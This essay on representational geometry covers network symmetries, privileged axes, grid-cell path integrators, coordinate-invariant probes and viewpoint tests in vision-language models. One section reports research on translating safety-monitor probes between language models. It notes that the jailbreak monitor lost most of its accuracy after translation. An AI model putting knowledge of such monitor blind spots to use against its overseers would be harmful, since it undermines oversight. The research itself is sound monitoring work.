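The elephant is possible in the first two classes. In the last two, the training data determine the similarities between hidden representations. In the hierarchy task, minimum representation norm gives similarities that follow the hierarchy, so items on nearby branches have similar hidden activity. Minimum weight norm gives similarities that reflect both the hierarchy and the statistics of the inputs. An observer would therefore need to know which quantity training had minimised, unless the inputs were uncorrelated and equally variable, because the two classes then coincide.

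Even these two classes leave some freedom. The example network could also use weights of −2 and −2, which would change its hidden activity from 8 to −8. With more hidden units, one can rotate or reflect the whole pattern of activity, which preserves the lengths of the hidden representations and the angles between them but can change the activity of any single unit. Small weights could thus justify claiming that a linear network represents canaries and robins similarly, but not that its fifth unit stands for birds.

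This matters to researchers who compare networks with each other or with brains. Braun and colleagues took random walks through the weights within each class. How well one network's hidden activity predicted another's depended mainly on the classes they belonged to, and only slightly on whether they computed the same function. A linear decoder trained on the hidden activity at the start of a walk soon failed, although the network's output never changed.

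### Pressures that act on the inside

Robustness to input noise does not determine the geometry of the hidden layer. If each input in the example has noise with variance σ², the expected squared error is (16 + (a₂b)²)σ². This is smallest when a₂ is zero, and is then the same whether a₁ and b are 8 and 0.5 or 2 and 2. Good performance on new data doesn't determine the geometry either. Braun and colleagues prove that networks with the lowest possible error on a second dataset can still have almost arbitrary hidden activity.

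Robustness to noise and generalisation to new inputs depend only on a network's outputs. Two networks that compute the same function respond identically to noisy and new inputs, so selecting for performance on those inputs cannot favour one network over the other.

Noise in the weights is different because it disturbs the inside of the network. In the example, the hidden activity multiplies any error in b, while b and the input multiply any error in a₁. If these errors have standard deviations of 0.1 in b and 0.025 in a₁, the expected squared error in the output is about 0.01(h² + b²). This is 0.32 for the minimum-representation-norm weights, 0.68 for the minimum-weight-norm weights, and 10.24 for the least-squares weights in the table. Braun and colleagues prove that the minimum-representation-norm class is always the most robust to this kind of noise. Noise in an animal's nervous system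 could favour one code for the home vector over another for a similar reason.

These theorems describe solutions but not how training reaches them. Training methods that penalise large weights push a network towards the minimum-weight-norm class, and Braun and colleagues point to evidence that ordinary training also somewhat favours such solutions. An outsider who knows that engineers used a weight penalty has reason to expect the corresponding geometry, but can confirm it only by examining the weights.

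### The same freedom in nonlinear networks

Braun and colleagues also trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. Starting from small random weights, the network developed similarities that reflected the task. They then adjusted its weights until the hidden activities for 1,024 training images together resembled a picture of two elephants, while requiring the network to assign every training image to the same digit as before. This condition is looser than the one in the linear case because the scores behind each decision could change.

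They also changed the trained network in ways that preserved its outputs exactly: using the rescaling symmetry of ReLU units, duplicating units and halving their outgoing weights, adding units with outgoing weights of zero, and altering the response to input directions that never occur in the data. As in the linear theory, only altering the response to unused input directions made the network more sensitive to input noise, and only the other changes made it more sensitive to weight noise. Duplication did the least harm because the noise in the copies partly averages out.

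*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) turns these observations into a theory of networks with one layer of nonlinear units. It proves that a broad class of symmetries changes the hidden activity only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features, where a feature is one unit's activity across all the inputs. For instance, two identical units with outgoing weights of 5 and −5 add a feature without affecting the output.

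One example is the XOR task, in which a network has to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Training from different random weights produced six distinct ReLU networks with two hidden units each. These fell into two families that solved the task with different functions, and the similarities in one family were almost uncorrelated with those in the other. The researchers then gave a network from one family an extra unit that computed a feature from the other, set its outgoing weight to zero, duplicated it and scaled up both copies. The network's function stayed the same, but its similarities moved towards those of the other family.

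Wider networks can contain more such features. Suppose a researcher compares a ReLU network's similarities with a fixed reference, such as brain recordings. Theiss and colleagues prove that the range of possible correlations grows with width until it reaches limits that don't depend on the network's function. If the number of test inputs is at most the input dimension plus one, the correlation can usually get arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. For 20 test inputs, 189 units beyond the minimum are enough to reach these limits.

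Theiss and colleagues dispute a popular explanation of why different networks often develop similar representations. The explanation, called the contravariance principle, is that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks trained on them should converge. They object that engineers usually make networks larger as tasks get harder, and the extra units can add as many solutions as the harder task removes. Some additional constraint on the networks' internals must therefore explain the similarity.

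Minimising the weights can create this pressure in nonlinear networks too. In the earlier ReLU example, ReLU(2x + 4) and 4 ReLU(0.5x + 1) gave the same outputs. The squares of the weights, including the bias, add up to 21 in the first version and 17.25 in the second. The total is smallest, at about 8.9, when the squares of the incoming weight and bias add up to the square of the outgoing weight. Minimising the total therefore fixes the unit's scale. It also removes features that don't affect the output, since their weights add to the total. Theiss and colleagues give conditions under which all minimum-weight networks related by a symmetry have the same similarities, whatever their width. They don't claim that their symmetries cover every pair of equivalent networks, and the theory doesn't extend to deeper networks.

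### Privileged axes

A ReLU layer also lacks the freedom to rotate that remains in a linear network, because ReLU acts on each unit separately. The units' axes are privileged, meaning that the network treats them differently from other directions, so rotating them would generally change the network's output.

In a transformer, the main hidden representation is the residual stream, a list of numbers that each layer takes as input and adds to. No activation function acts on these numbers one by one. The layers multiply them by matrices, which could largely compensate if the residual stream were rotated. The architecture therefore gives little reason to expect any one number to be more meaningful than a random mixture of them.

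de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested this on 12 language models from six families. They gave two models the same 627 sentences. For each unit in one model, they found the unit in the other whose activity correlated with it most closely on some of the sentences, and measured the correlation on the rest. Then they rotated one model's representation at random and repeated the procedure. A rotation preserves all distances between representations, so it can affect the result only by changing the axes.

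The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but the original axes scored higher in all 12 pairs of models. Rotations also weakened the match between single units and linguistic features such as grammatical correctness. However, the best rotation the researchers found did far better than the original axes. They call the axes "partially canonical", which seems fair because a single unit is a slightly better guide to what a model represents than a random direction, but a much worse one than a well-chosen direction.

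Most of this preference comes from training. In pairs of untrained models, the advantage of the original axes averaged 0.003, too little to distinguish from zero. By the end of training it had risen to 0.014.

One possible cause is Adam, an optimiser commonly used to train language models. An optimiser uses the gradient, which measures how each weight affects the error, to change the weights. Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, so its step doesn't depend on the choice of axes. Adam also divides each weight's change by the recent size of that weight's gradient, which makes the direction of its step depend on the axes in which the weights are written. For example, if the first gradient is (3, 4), Adam's first step points along (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam steps along (1, 0), which is (0.6, 0.8) in the original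 axes.

Adam clearly affects the axes of transformers to some extent. *S2D* (2026) summarises evidence that excess kurtosis rises above 100 in the hidden activity of models trained with Adam and stays much lower with plain gradient descent. Excess kurtosis is zero for a bell curve and large when a few values are extreme. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduces a version of Adam that rotates the gradients before scaling them, and reports that the extreme values almost disappear.

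It is less clear that Adam explains the result of de Varda and colleagues. Their result concerns many coordinates that each carry slightly more meaning than chance, which differs from having a few extreme coordinates. They also left out the first token of every sentence because its huge activity inflated the results. They suggest that Adam may lead some coordinates of the residual stream to take most of their input from a few units inside the layers. Those units have activation functions, so their axes are privileged, and the coordinates could inherit their responses. Training the same model with ordinary and rotated Adam, then repeating the matching procedure, would be a good test.

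### Axes shared with brains

de Varda and colleagues also compared the models with brain scans of people reading the same sentences. They matched each voxel, a small block of brain tissue, with a single unit. A random rotation of the models' axes reduced the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another, and all 12 models showed a drop in both. Since a voxel contains a great many neurons, this is evidence of shared axes at the scale of tissue, not of matching neurons.

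The effect seems to be stronger in sensory systems than in language models. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) asked whether the responses of individual neurons are arbitrary. According to de Varda and colleagues' account of their later work, the original axes of sensory brain areas and of artificial networks for vision and hearing also match better than rotated ones. They come much closer to the best possible match than those of language models do.

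The brain has neurons that respond selectively to faces or food, perhaps because those things are important to people. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* points out that artificial networks also develop units selective for particular categories, although faces and food have no biological importance for them. The paper hypothesizes that such category-selective axes improve performance in any network whose activation functions treat units separately. If so, an observer who knew something about a network's architecture would know which axes to examine first, but not what each represents.

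### Path integrators shaped by their inputs

Researchers have trained or evolved many networks to perform path integration and then examined the codes inside them. In the networks that Vickerstaff and Di Paolo evolved with a genetic algorithm, the code followed closely from the inputs. Their simulated animal had two compass sensors, whose responses followed cosine curves that peaked at headings 45° on either side of east. The successful networks added up these responses over time, so they stored distances along exactly those two directions.

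The researchers tested several compasses with a type of network that can multiply one signal by another. With the cosine compass, the best network of this type got home in 904 of 1,000 trials at constant speed. When the researchers replaced the cosine curve with straight-line segments, the best network succeeded in 399. With narrowly tuned sensors, modelled on the head-direction cells of rats, it succeeded in 56. Each figure comes from the best of three runs, so the failures may reflect a limited search. But the results suggest that networks settled on the geocentric Cartesian code because the cosine compass had already done most of the computation that code requires.

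The networks that Haferlach and colleagues evolved in 2007 also received compass signals and developed a geocentric code, so the result doesn't show which code a network would develop if it sensed only its own turns.

### The dispute over grid-like codes

Researchers have argued longest over networks that develop patterns like those of grid cells, neurons found in the brains of mammals. A grid cell is active at many places in an enclosure that form a triangular lattice, whereas a place cell is typically active at only one. Many neuroscientists think that grid cells support path integration. If networks trained only on path integration developed the same lattice, this would suggest the task favours it.

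Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, reported grid-like patterns in networks of this kind, and Banino and colleagues reported them in a larger navigation system the same year. However, *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of the field, notes that many of Cueva and Wei's patterns were square instead of hexagonal. It also repeats Sorscher and colleagues' concern that Banino's units were no more grid-like than smoothed noise.

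Sorscher and colleagues obtained regular hexagonal patterns from networks trained to output the activity of simulated place cells. In 2022, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete replied in *No free lunch from deep learning in neuroscience* that such patterns depend on the readouts researchers choose, so they do not follow from path integration alone.

The choice of readout does matter a great deal. The simulated place cells have a centre-surround shape, which is the difference between a narrow bump of activity and a wider one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of leaky dynamics on predictive path integration accuracy*, use bumps with standard deviations of σ₁ = 20 cm and σ₂ = 40 cm. To see which patterns such targets favour, imagine ripples across the floor with wavelength λ, and let k = 2π/λ. Ignoring the walls, the ripples contribute to the targets in proportion to

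e^(−σ₁²k²/2) − e^(−σ₂²k²/2)

This is close to zero for very long and very short ripples. It is largest when k² = 2 ln(σ₂²/σ₁²)/(σ₂² − σ₁²), a wavelength of about 131 cm. Hidden units that repeat at roughly this spacing are therefore the most useful for producing the targets. Doubling both widths would double the favoured spacing. Without the wider bump, the longest ripples would contribute most, and the targets would not favour a repeating pattern at any particular scale.

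A favoured spacing alone could produce stripes or squares instead of hexagons. In Sorscher and colleagues' theory, hexagons also require that the hidden units' activity never falls below zero.

Tang, Barron and Bogacz (2024), in *Learning Grid Cells by Predictive Coding*, found hexagonal patterns even in a network that did no path integration. The network, which had 256 hidden units, only had to reconstruct the activity of 512 place cells at 900 separate locations. The patterns disappeared when the researchers allowed negative activity, or when they stopped penalising the network for using many units at once. Tang and colleagues think Sorscher and colleagues resolved the controversy by proving that path integration is sufficient for grid cells under certain implementation choices. But that proof is compatible with Schaeffer and colleagues' objection, and Tang and colleagues' own result supports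 the objection, because the same choices produce hexagonal patterns without path integration.

The 2026 review gives path integration a smaller role. According to the review, the need to encode location efficiently can produce hexagonal patterns by itself, but the lattices of different units then point in different directions. Training on path integration aligns them, as in real grid cells.

### Later networks with other objectives

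Recent work has varied the training set-up more widely. Zhang and colleagues added a leak to the hidden units and obtained clearer grids and more accurate positions. However, they kept the centre-surround targets and supplied velocity along fixed axes on the ground, so the network never had to convert body-relative movements into geocentric ones.

Fang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding*, report triangular lattices in a network that predicts its future position and heading from past velocity commands. They argue that the lattice forms without explicit spatial labels and is how the network masters the task. The evidence for the second claim is weak. The lattices became more regular as the errors fell, but training could have produced both without either causing the other. Disabling the path integrator made navigation worse, which shows that the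 system needs path integration but doesn't show that it needs a lattice.

*A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (2026) is a better challenge to the readout objection. Its network must predict the next sensory observation from distorted earlier ones and from signals about its own turns and movements. It has no place-cell targets, yet both grid-like and place-like units develop in the same hidden layer. The modellers also required each unit to be either excitatory or inhibitory. The result therefore shows that a lattice can form without hand-made place cells, but not that every network that navigates will form one.

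Other path integrators have no obvious lattice. In *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, Hawes and Nolan (2026) rewarded simulated animals for stopping at the right place, mostly on a straight track. The networks received speed as an input and had to add it up when no cue marked the place. Many units became ramps, whose activity rose or fell steadily as the animal approached the reward. Two combinations of unit activities were enough to decode the animal's location. When the researchers held these two combinations at values that normally occurred near the reward, the animal stopped all along the track.

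This simple code did not account for everything the network did. Hawes and Nolan split the connections between units into components, from strongest to weakest. With only the strongest five, the network still earned more than 75% of its rewards at the speeds used in training. At half those speeds, it failed on trials without cues even with the strongest 128. The weaker connections corrected errors that appeared whenever the speed changed, so someone who had correctly guessed the main code from the training set-up would have missed the corrections that made it reliable.

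### Guessing a code from the training set-up

An observer who knows the set-up can often make a reasonable guess about the frame. A network that receives velocity along fixed axes on the ground and must output a location on the ground probably uses a geocentric code. But the type of input alone is not enough for this guess. In the co-emergence model, the movement signals were relative to the simulated animal, yet the network still developed units tied to places on the ground, presumably because it had to predict the sensory input it would receive there.

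Chance also affects which representations a network learns. de Varda and colleagues compared two copies of a small language model that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices in training. The best-matching units had an average correlation of 0.30, not much higher than the 0.27 for models in general. A correlation of 0.30 means that one unit accounts for about 9% of the variation in the other. Even someone who knew everything about the architecture and training method would therefore be able to predict little about what a particular unit does.

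The overall structure of a representation can be more predictable. Hawes and Nolan examined 162 networks and found similar low-dimensional codes for location across different random seeds and training settings. For a small network, an observer could train several copies and identify the internal features they all share. Those features would be a good guess for a copy that nobody had examined. Outsiders can rarely do this for a commercial language model, because they lack both the details of its training and the means to repeat it.

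## Which claims about hidden representations survive a change of coordinates

Researchers may claim that a network represents toxicity, that one of its neurons stands for a concept, or that it stores a scene from the camera's viewpoint. The network's outputs can establish such a claim only if it is true of every model that produces those outputs. Under the conditions of the linear-readout theorem, the last-layer representations of language models with the same outputs differ at most by an affine transformation, so we can check whether a claim remains true under such transformations.

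### Tea and coffee under a shear

Suppose a model represents texts about tea as (1, 0) and texts about coffee as (0, 1). A shear that adds the second number to the first turns (a, b) into (a + b, b), which leaves tea at (1, 0) and moves coffee to (1, 1). Replacing each token's readout row (u, v) with (u, v − u) keeps every score the same.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property from a hidden representation. A linear probe multiplies each number in the representation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold.

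| | Original model | Sheared model |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Coffee | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Cosine of the angle between them | 0 | 0.71 |
| Texts that activate the first number | tea only | tea and coffee |
| Linear probe | a − b | a − 2b |
| Probe's totals for tea and coffee | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 |

After the change of coordinates, the linear probe still separates tea from coffee as well as before, once its weights are adjusted. But the two concepts are no longer perpendicular, and the first number is no longer a tea neuron. The table below sorts some common claims by whether they survive a change of coordinates.

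| Claim about the final layer | After a rotation | After any affine change |
|---|---|---|
| A linear probe can separate two groups of texts | still true | still true |
| Two pairs of texts differ by the same vector | still true | still true |
| Two concepts are perpendicular | still true | can become false |
| One text is closer to a second than to a third | still true | can become false |
| A single neuron carries a concept | can become false | can become false |

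Linear decodability survives a change of coordinates because, under the theorem's conditions, the scores determine the final representation through a linear map. An outsider with the full list of scores could therefore train the same probe on them.

If a probe can read a property from a model's hidden representation, some probe can still read it after a change of coordinates, but training may not find that probe. For example, if a model divides one hidden number by 1,000, a probe needs a weight 1,000 times larger to use that number as before, and a training method that penalises large weights may not find that weight. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the property.

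No single affine transformation turns geocentric coordinates into egocentric ones, because the rotation depends on the heading. So if two models meet the theorem's conditions, they can't have a geocentric final layer in one and an egocentric final layer in the other. But the theorem doesn't cover earlier layers, so we can identify the frame in which information reaches the readout from a model's outputs without learning which frame the model stored it in.

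### Probes that don't depend on the axes

Lee and Kondor asked which families of probes can support claims that don't depend on the choice of axes. They required that any family containing a probe also contain the matching probe for every affine change of the representation. They also required the family to have a finite number of adjustable coefficients, because a sufficiently flexible probe could learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the network.

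They proved that, among continuous functions, only polynomials up to some fixed degree meet both requirements. A representation with a single number x shows why other functions fail:

- Shifting sin x gives a mixture of sin x and cos x, which a small family could contain. But rescaling x gives sin 2x, sin 3x and so on without end.
- Shifting ReLU(x) moves its kink, and each new position of the kink requires another function.
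- Shifting x² by 1 gives x² + 2x + 1. A family that contains x², x and a constant already includes this, and every other shift or rescaling.

Linear probes are the family of degree 1. Quadratic probes are the family of degree 2, and can also multiply two hidden numbers together. Some properties need a quadratic probe. Suppose two features each take the value 1 or −1, and the probe must detect whether they match. The matching cases are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the non-matching cases are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both pairs have the same midpoint, so no straight line separates them, but the product of the features does. When Lee and Kondor hid two such features in a list of 64 numbers, linear probes were right 50.1% of the time and quadratic probes 100%.

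Researchers often keep large probes simple by allowing only a few terms, but the number of terms a probe needs depends on the axes. A rotation can turn the single term a² into the three terms 0.64a² − 0.96ab + 0.36b². Lee and Kondor fitted quadratic probes to artificial data and then applied 20 random affine changes. The full probes, rewritten in the new coordinates, gave the same scores to within about a hundred-billionth. Probes that had to keep their original 50 terms did far worse than guessing the average every time. That test was harsh, since a researcher could choose new terms, but a claim that a property needs only 50 terms would still depend on the axes.

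Restricting a quadratic probe to a product of two linear scores is a better way to keep it small, because the product keeps that form after any invertible linear change of coordinates. Lee and Kondor tested such probes on whether a subject and a verb agree in number, which again depends on whether two features match. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On three small language models, the product probes scored 0.90 to 0.96, linear probes 0.73 to 0.76, and full quadratic probes 0.82 to 0.87. The full quadratic probes overfitted because they had so many coefficients.

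Claims about single neurons are still meaningful under this classification. Someone who can inspect a particular network can find out what its fifth neuron responds to, and a network's axes may be partly privileged. But a finding about that neuron applies to the network inspected, not to every network that behaves like it.

### Moving a safety monitor to another model

If linear information survives a change of model, a probe trained on one model should work on another after translation. Lee and Kondor tested this with probes that flag unsafe text. The exact theorem does not guarantee success here, because two separately trained models are not equivalent.

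Lee and Kondor's method compares only the parts of the representations that the probes use. If every probe ignores a direction, the two models may differ in that direction without affecting any probe. Lee and Kondor discard such directions and call what remains the probe-visible quotient. They trained 11 probes on Qwen-7B, ran that model and a second one on the same unlabelled texts, and fitted a linear map between the two quotients. They then tested the translated probes on the second model, using labels only to score them.

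| AUROC of the monitor | Qwen-7B (source) | Mistral-7B | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Jailbreaking (attempts to get round safety rules) | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Harmful content | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Sentiment | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| Moderation | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.51 |

Most of the monitors still worked well when translated between two families of models, which is good evidence that the models represent similar information in linearly related ways. The jailbreaking monitor lost most of its usefulness, so we can't assume that a translated monitor works without testing it. When the researchers also used the translated probes to choose the best of eight answers to each prompt, the share of harmful prompts that Mistral-7B substantively answered fell from 73.8% to 58.4%.

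The quotient can also show that a new monitor depends on directions the existing probes don't cover. Only 1.4% of a probe for privacy violations lay within the span of one bank of probes, and its AUROC on Mistral-7B was 0.68 through the quotient, compared with 0.93 from aligning the complete representations. Lee and Kondor count well-performing but uncovered monitors like this as silent failures, which seems too harsh, since the monitors did work. The quotient's advantage is that it shows the gap in coverage before anyone has labels to test the monitor with.

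### Equivalent networks with different similarities

Researchers often compare networks by the dot products between each network's own representations of different stimuli, because rotating the axes doesn't change these dot products. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) show in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* that such comparisons can still be confounded when the stimuli have a symmetry.

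Their simplest example is a ring of four neurons that represents a direction. The neurons' preferred directions are 90° apart, and each neuron's activity is the cosine of the angle between its preferred direction and the stimulus, or zero if the cosine is negative. The network's designer still has to choose the first neuron's preferred direction.

| | First neuron at 0° | First neuron at 45° |
|---|---|---|
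| Activity for a stimulus at 0° | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) |
| Activity for a stimulus at 90° | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) |
| Dot product | 0 | 0.5 |

Subtracting the activities of opposite neurons recovers the direction exactly from either code, apart from a fixed rotation that the readout can undo. Yet the two directions appear unrelated in one network's representation and fairly similar in the other's. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that the two codes are equally good for any task that treats all directions alike. This remains true with noise that depends only on the neurons' activity.

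Braun and colleagues already showed, with elephant-shaped representations, that equivalent networks can have very different representational similarities. Their construction used a great deal of freedom, but here rotating the whole set of preferred directions is enough to produce such differences.

The same thing happened in networks that learned their own codes. The researchers trained 1,000 small networks to reproduce 180 rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. Among the networks with 15 active neurons, a standard similarity score for pairs of networks fell steadily as the difference in their offsets grew (correlation −0.91). The offset had almost no relation to how well a network reproduced the images (correlation 0.03). Someone looking only at the similarity scores might conclude that the networks had found different solutions.

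More neurons can reduce the problem. If each neuron responds to half the ring and the number of neurons, n, is a multiple of four, turning the preferred directions changes the normalised similarity by at most (2/n) tan(π/n). This maximum is 0.5 for four neurons, 0.10 for eight and 0.02 for sixteen. But the problem persists if the neurons respond to narrower ranges, and training sometimes made 15 neurons line up in only four directions.

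Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth still see reasons to measure similarity. A difference in similarities is a real difference between two codes, and it matters when asking whether neurons mix several directions. It also matters for function if the task treats some directions differently, as reading upright letters does. They found that similarities in three standard vision models change when the images rotate, but they present this only as proof that it can happen, because the tasks those models learned probably don't treat all rotations alike.

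### What access to activations leaves open

Researchers with full access to a network can measure and change every hidden activation, so they can determine which neurons respond to tea. But they usually want to know which algorithm the network follows, and that question can remain unanswered even when they know every weight.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on a network small enough to search exhaustively. It had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is true and that the inputs are not both true. Another checks whether only the first input is true or only the second is.

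The researchers looked for explanations in two ways. First, they identified 85 parts of the network that could each compute XOR alone, which was every such part. On average, they could interpret the units of each part as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. Second, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons whose activity matched the algorithms' intermediate steps, even when the researchers altered that activity. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

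These counts exaggerate the disagreement, because two explanations count as different if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and a part counts separately from the same part with one unnecessary connection added. A more serious problem is that two different algorithms both matched the network perfectly. The problem also persisted in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

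Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may not need to be unique if people only want to use it to predict or control a network. That standard is reasonable for a safety monitor, but it doesn't help identify which coordinate frame a network uses, since explanations based on different frames may predict and control the network equally well.

### How a polar store can pass a Cartesian test

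Tests that alter a network's activity are often interchanges. Suppose a network has tracked a walk to 3 m east and 4 m north of home, and we suspect it stores distances east and north. We run it on a second walk, which ends 6 m east and 1 m north, and copy only the east value from the second run into the first. If we are right, the network should head home as if it were 6 m east and 4 m north.

A network that stores positions in polar coordinates can pass the same test if we allow a nonlinear translation. It stores 5 m and 53.1° for the first walk, and 6.08 m and 9.5° for the second. We convert both to Cartesian coordinates, replace the first walk's east value with the second's, and convert the result back to 7.21 m and 33.7°. The network then heads home as if from (6, 4), so the test supports a Cartesian algorithm even though the network stores a distance and an angle.

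*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves much more generally that, with no limit on the translation, any algorithm for a task passes such tests on any network that solves the task, as long as a few conditions hold. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different hidden states, that for every output each layer has a state that produces it, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm. If every hidden state identifies its input, a sufficiently complicated translation can compute the values the algorithm's variables would have had and select a state that gives the required output.

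In practice, such translations can even succeed on networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested language models on sentences in which one person gives something to another, and the models had to name the recipient. Models with random weights matched the proposed algorithm perfectly under a nonlinear translation. Under linear translations, the match improved roughly as the model learned the task.

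The learned translation for this task failed on sentences with new names, so testing on such names is a good way to detect a translation that has memorised its examples. These tests don't remove the ambiguity, because the conversion from polar to Cartesian coordinates works for every position except home.

Allowing only linear translations would exclude the polar network in the example. One reason to do this is that each layer of a network begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, so the next layer can most directly use linearly encoded information. But this is an assumption about how networks store information, and several layers together can use a nonlinear code. As with Kalman's linear systems, the assumption makes the answer more specific by excluding alternatives before the test begins.

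### The viewpoint of an answer

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, have renewed the dispute over egocentric and geocentric codes. Whether a ball in a picture is to the left of a car depends on whether we take the viewpoint of the camera, the car or a person in the scene. In *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024) moved a ball round various objects in steps of 10° and asked nine models such questions. When the question didn't specify a viewpoint, six of the models mostly answered from the camera's, and the other three showed no clear preference. When it specified the car's or the person's viewpoint, the models' accuracy was close to chance.

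Lee and colleagues present the test as a way to find out which coordinate systems the models' internal representations use, but they measured only the probabilities of answering yes and no. English speakers usually say that a ball is in front of another if it is nearer to them, whereas Hausa speakers usually mean that it is further away. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4o followed the English convention in Hausa too, which suggests that the test shows how the model uses words for "front". The model could use them this way with any internal representation that contains the balls' positions.

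In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude from answers alone that models default to their own visual reference frame. They showed 103 models a card with characters such as "81" and asked what a toy monkey on the other side would read. About 76% of the answers repeated the camera's view and 9% were correct, although guessing would give 25%. But a model that can't rotate the characters might repeat what is on the card whatever frame it uses, and in a subset of 24 models, accuracy averaged only 26% when the task was just to rotate them. The answer key is also doubtful, because it turns the characters upside down, while the paper describes an upright card with the monkey facing its back.

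The results of changing the input can be just as ambiguous. *Allocentric Perceiver* (2026) reports that removing the image lowered one model's performance on egocentric tasks by 14.8% but raised it by 1.1% on allocentric ones. The paper attributes this to interference from the camera's view, but the model may not have used the image in the allocentric tasks. *AlloEgo-VLM* (2026) addresses inconsistent answers by training models on examples that specify the viewpoint. Such training can teach a model a convention for answering without changing how it stores the scene.

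*Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose* (Guo, Ren and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that an answer's viewpoint can change independently of what a model knows. Its pictures show numbered blocks on a table, with a figure called the director on the far side. A partition hides the largest block from the director, who says "move the largest block". The model should choose the largest block that the director can see.

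The researchers compared otherwise identical prompts with and without a question about which blocks the director could see. In six GPT models, adding the question raised the share of replies that chose the hidden block by 12 to 88 percentage points, even though the models mostly answered it correctly. They evidently had information about the director's view but still chose from their own. The extra question had little effect when the prompt asked which block the director meant instead of which block the model would move.

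The wording of the request also mattered. Asking which block the director wanted the model to move reduced choices of the hidden block by 12 to 76 points. When the prompt stated that the director did not know about hidden blocks or refer to them, fewer than 1% of replies gave a correct report but still chose the hidden block. GPT-6 Astra chose the hidden block in only 2 of 800 replies, but the researchers did not test it without the extra question.

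Guo and colleagues suggest that after the extra question about the director's view, models may interpret the question about their own move as asking about their own view. The written reasoning of one open model, Qwen3.8-27B, supports this. The model took "the largest block" to mean the largest in its own view in 39% of cases with the extra question and 12% without it. In 318 of the 334 cases where it chose the hidden block after the extra question, it wrote in its reasoning that the director couldn't see that block.

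### Questions for a claim about a frame

If someone claims that a vision-language model stores scenes egocentrically because it usually answers from the camera's viewpoint, we should ask for which other codes they predicted the model's answers. The model could store positions relative to the room and convert them to the camera's view just before answering, as a fruit fly's brain converts a goal direction into a steering signal. The camera-centred answers are evidence against this alternative only if someone has worked out how such a model would answer.

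If two hypotheses about the model's coordinate frame predict the same answers, telling them apart requires a further assumption. This might be that converting between the frames is too difficult for the model, or that the model stores positions in a form that a linear probe can read. Under the second assumption, someone with access to the activations could move the camera around a fixed scene and test whether a linear probe recovers positions relative to the room or to the camera. If it recovers both, they could alter each set of values separately and check which alteration changes the answer.

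We should also ask which inputs the researchers tested. A model that answers from the camera's viewpoint when the prompt doesn't specify one may switch when the prompt names another person. One extra question can move its choices by 88 points. Two models that agree on every picture from a fixed camera can still disagree when the camera moves.
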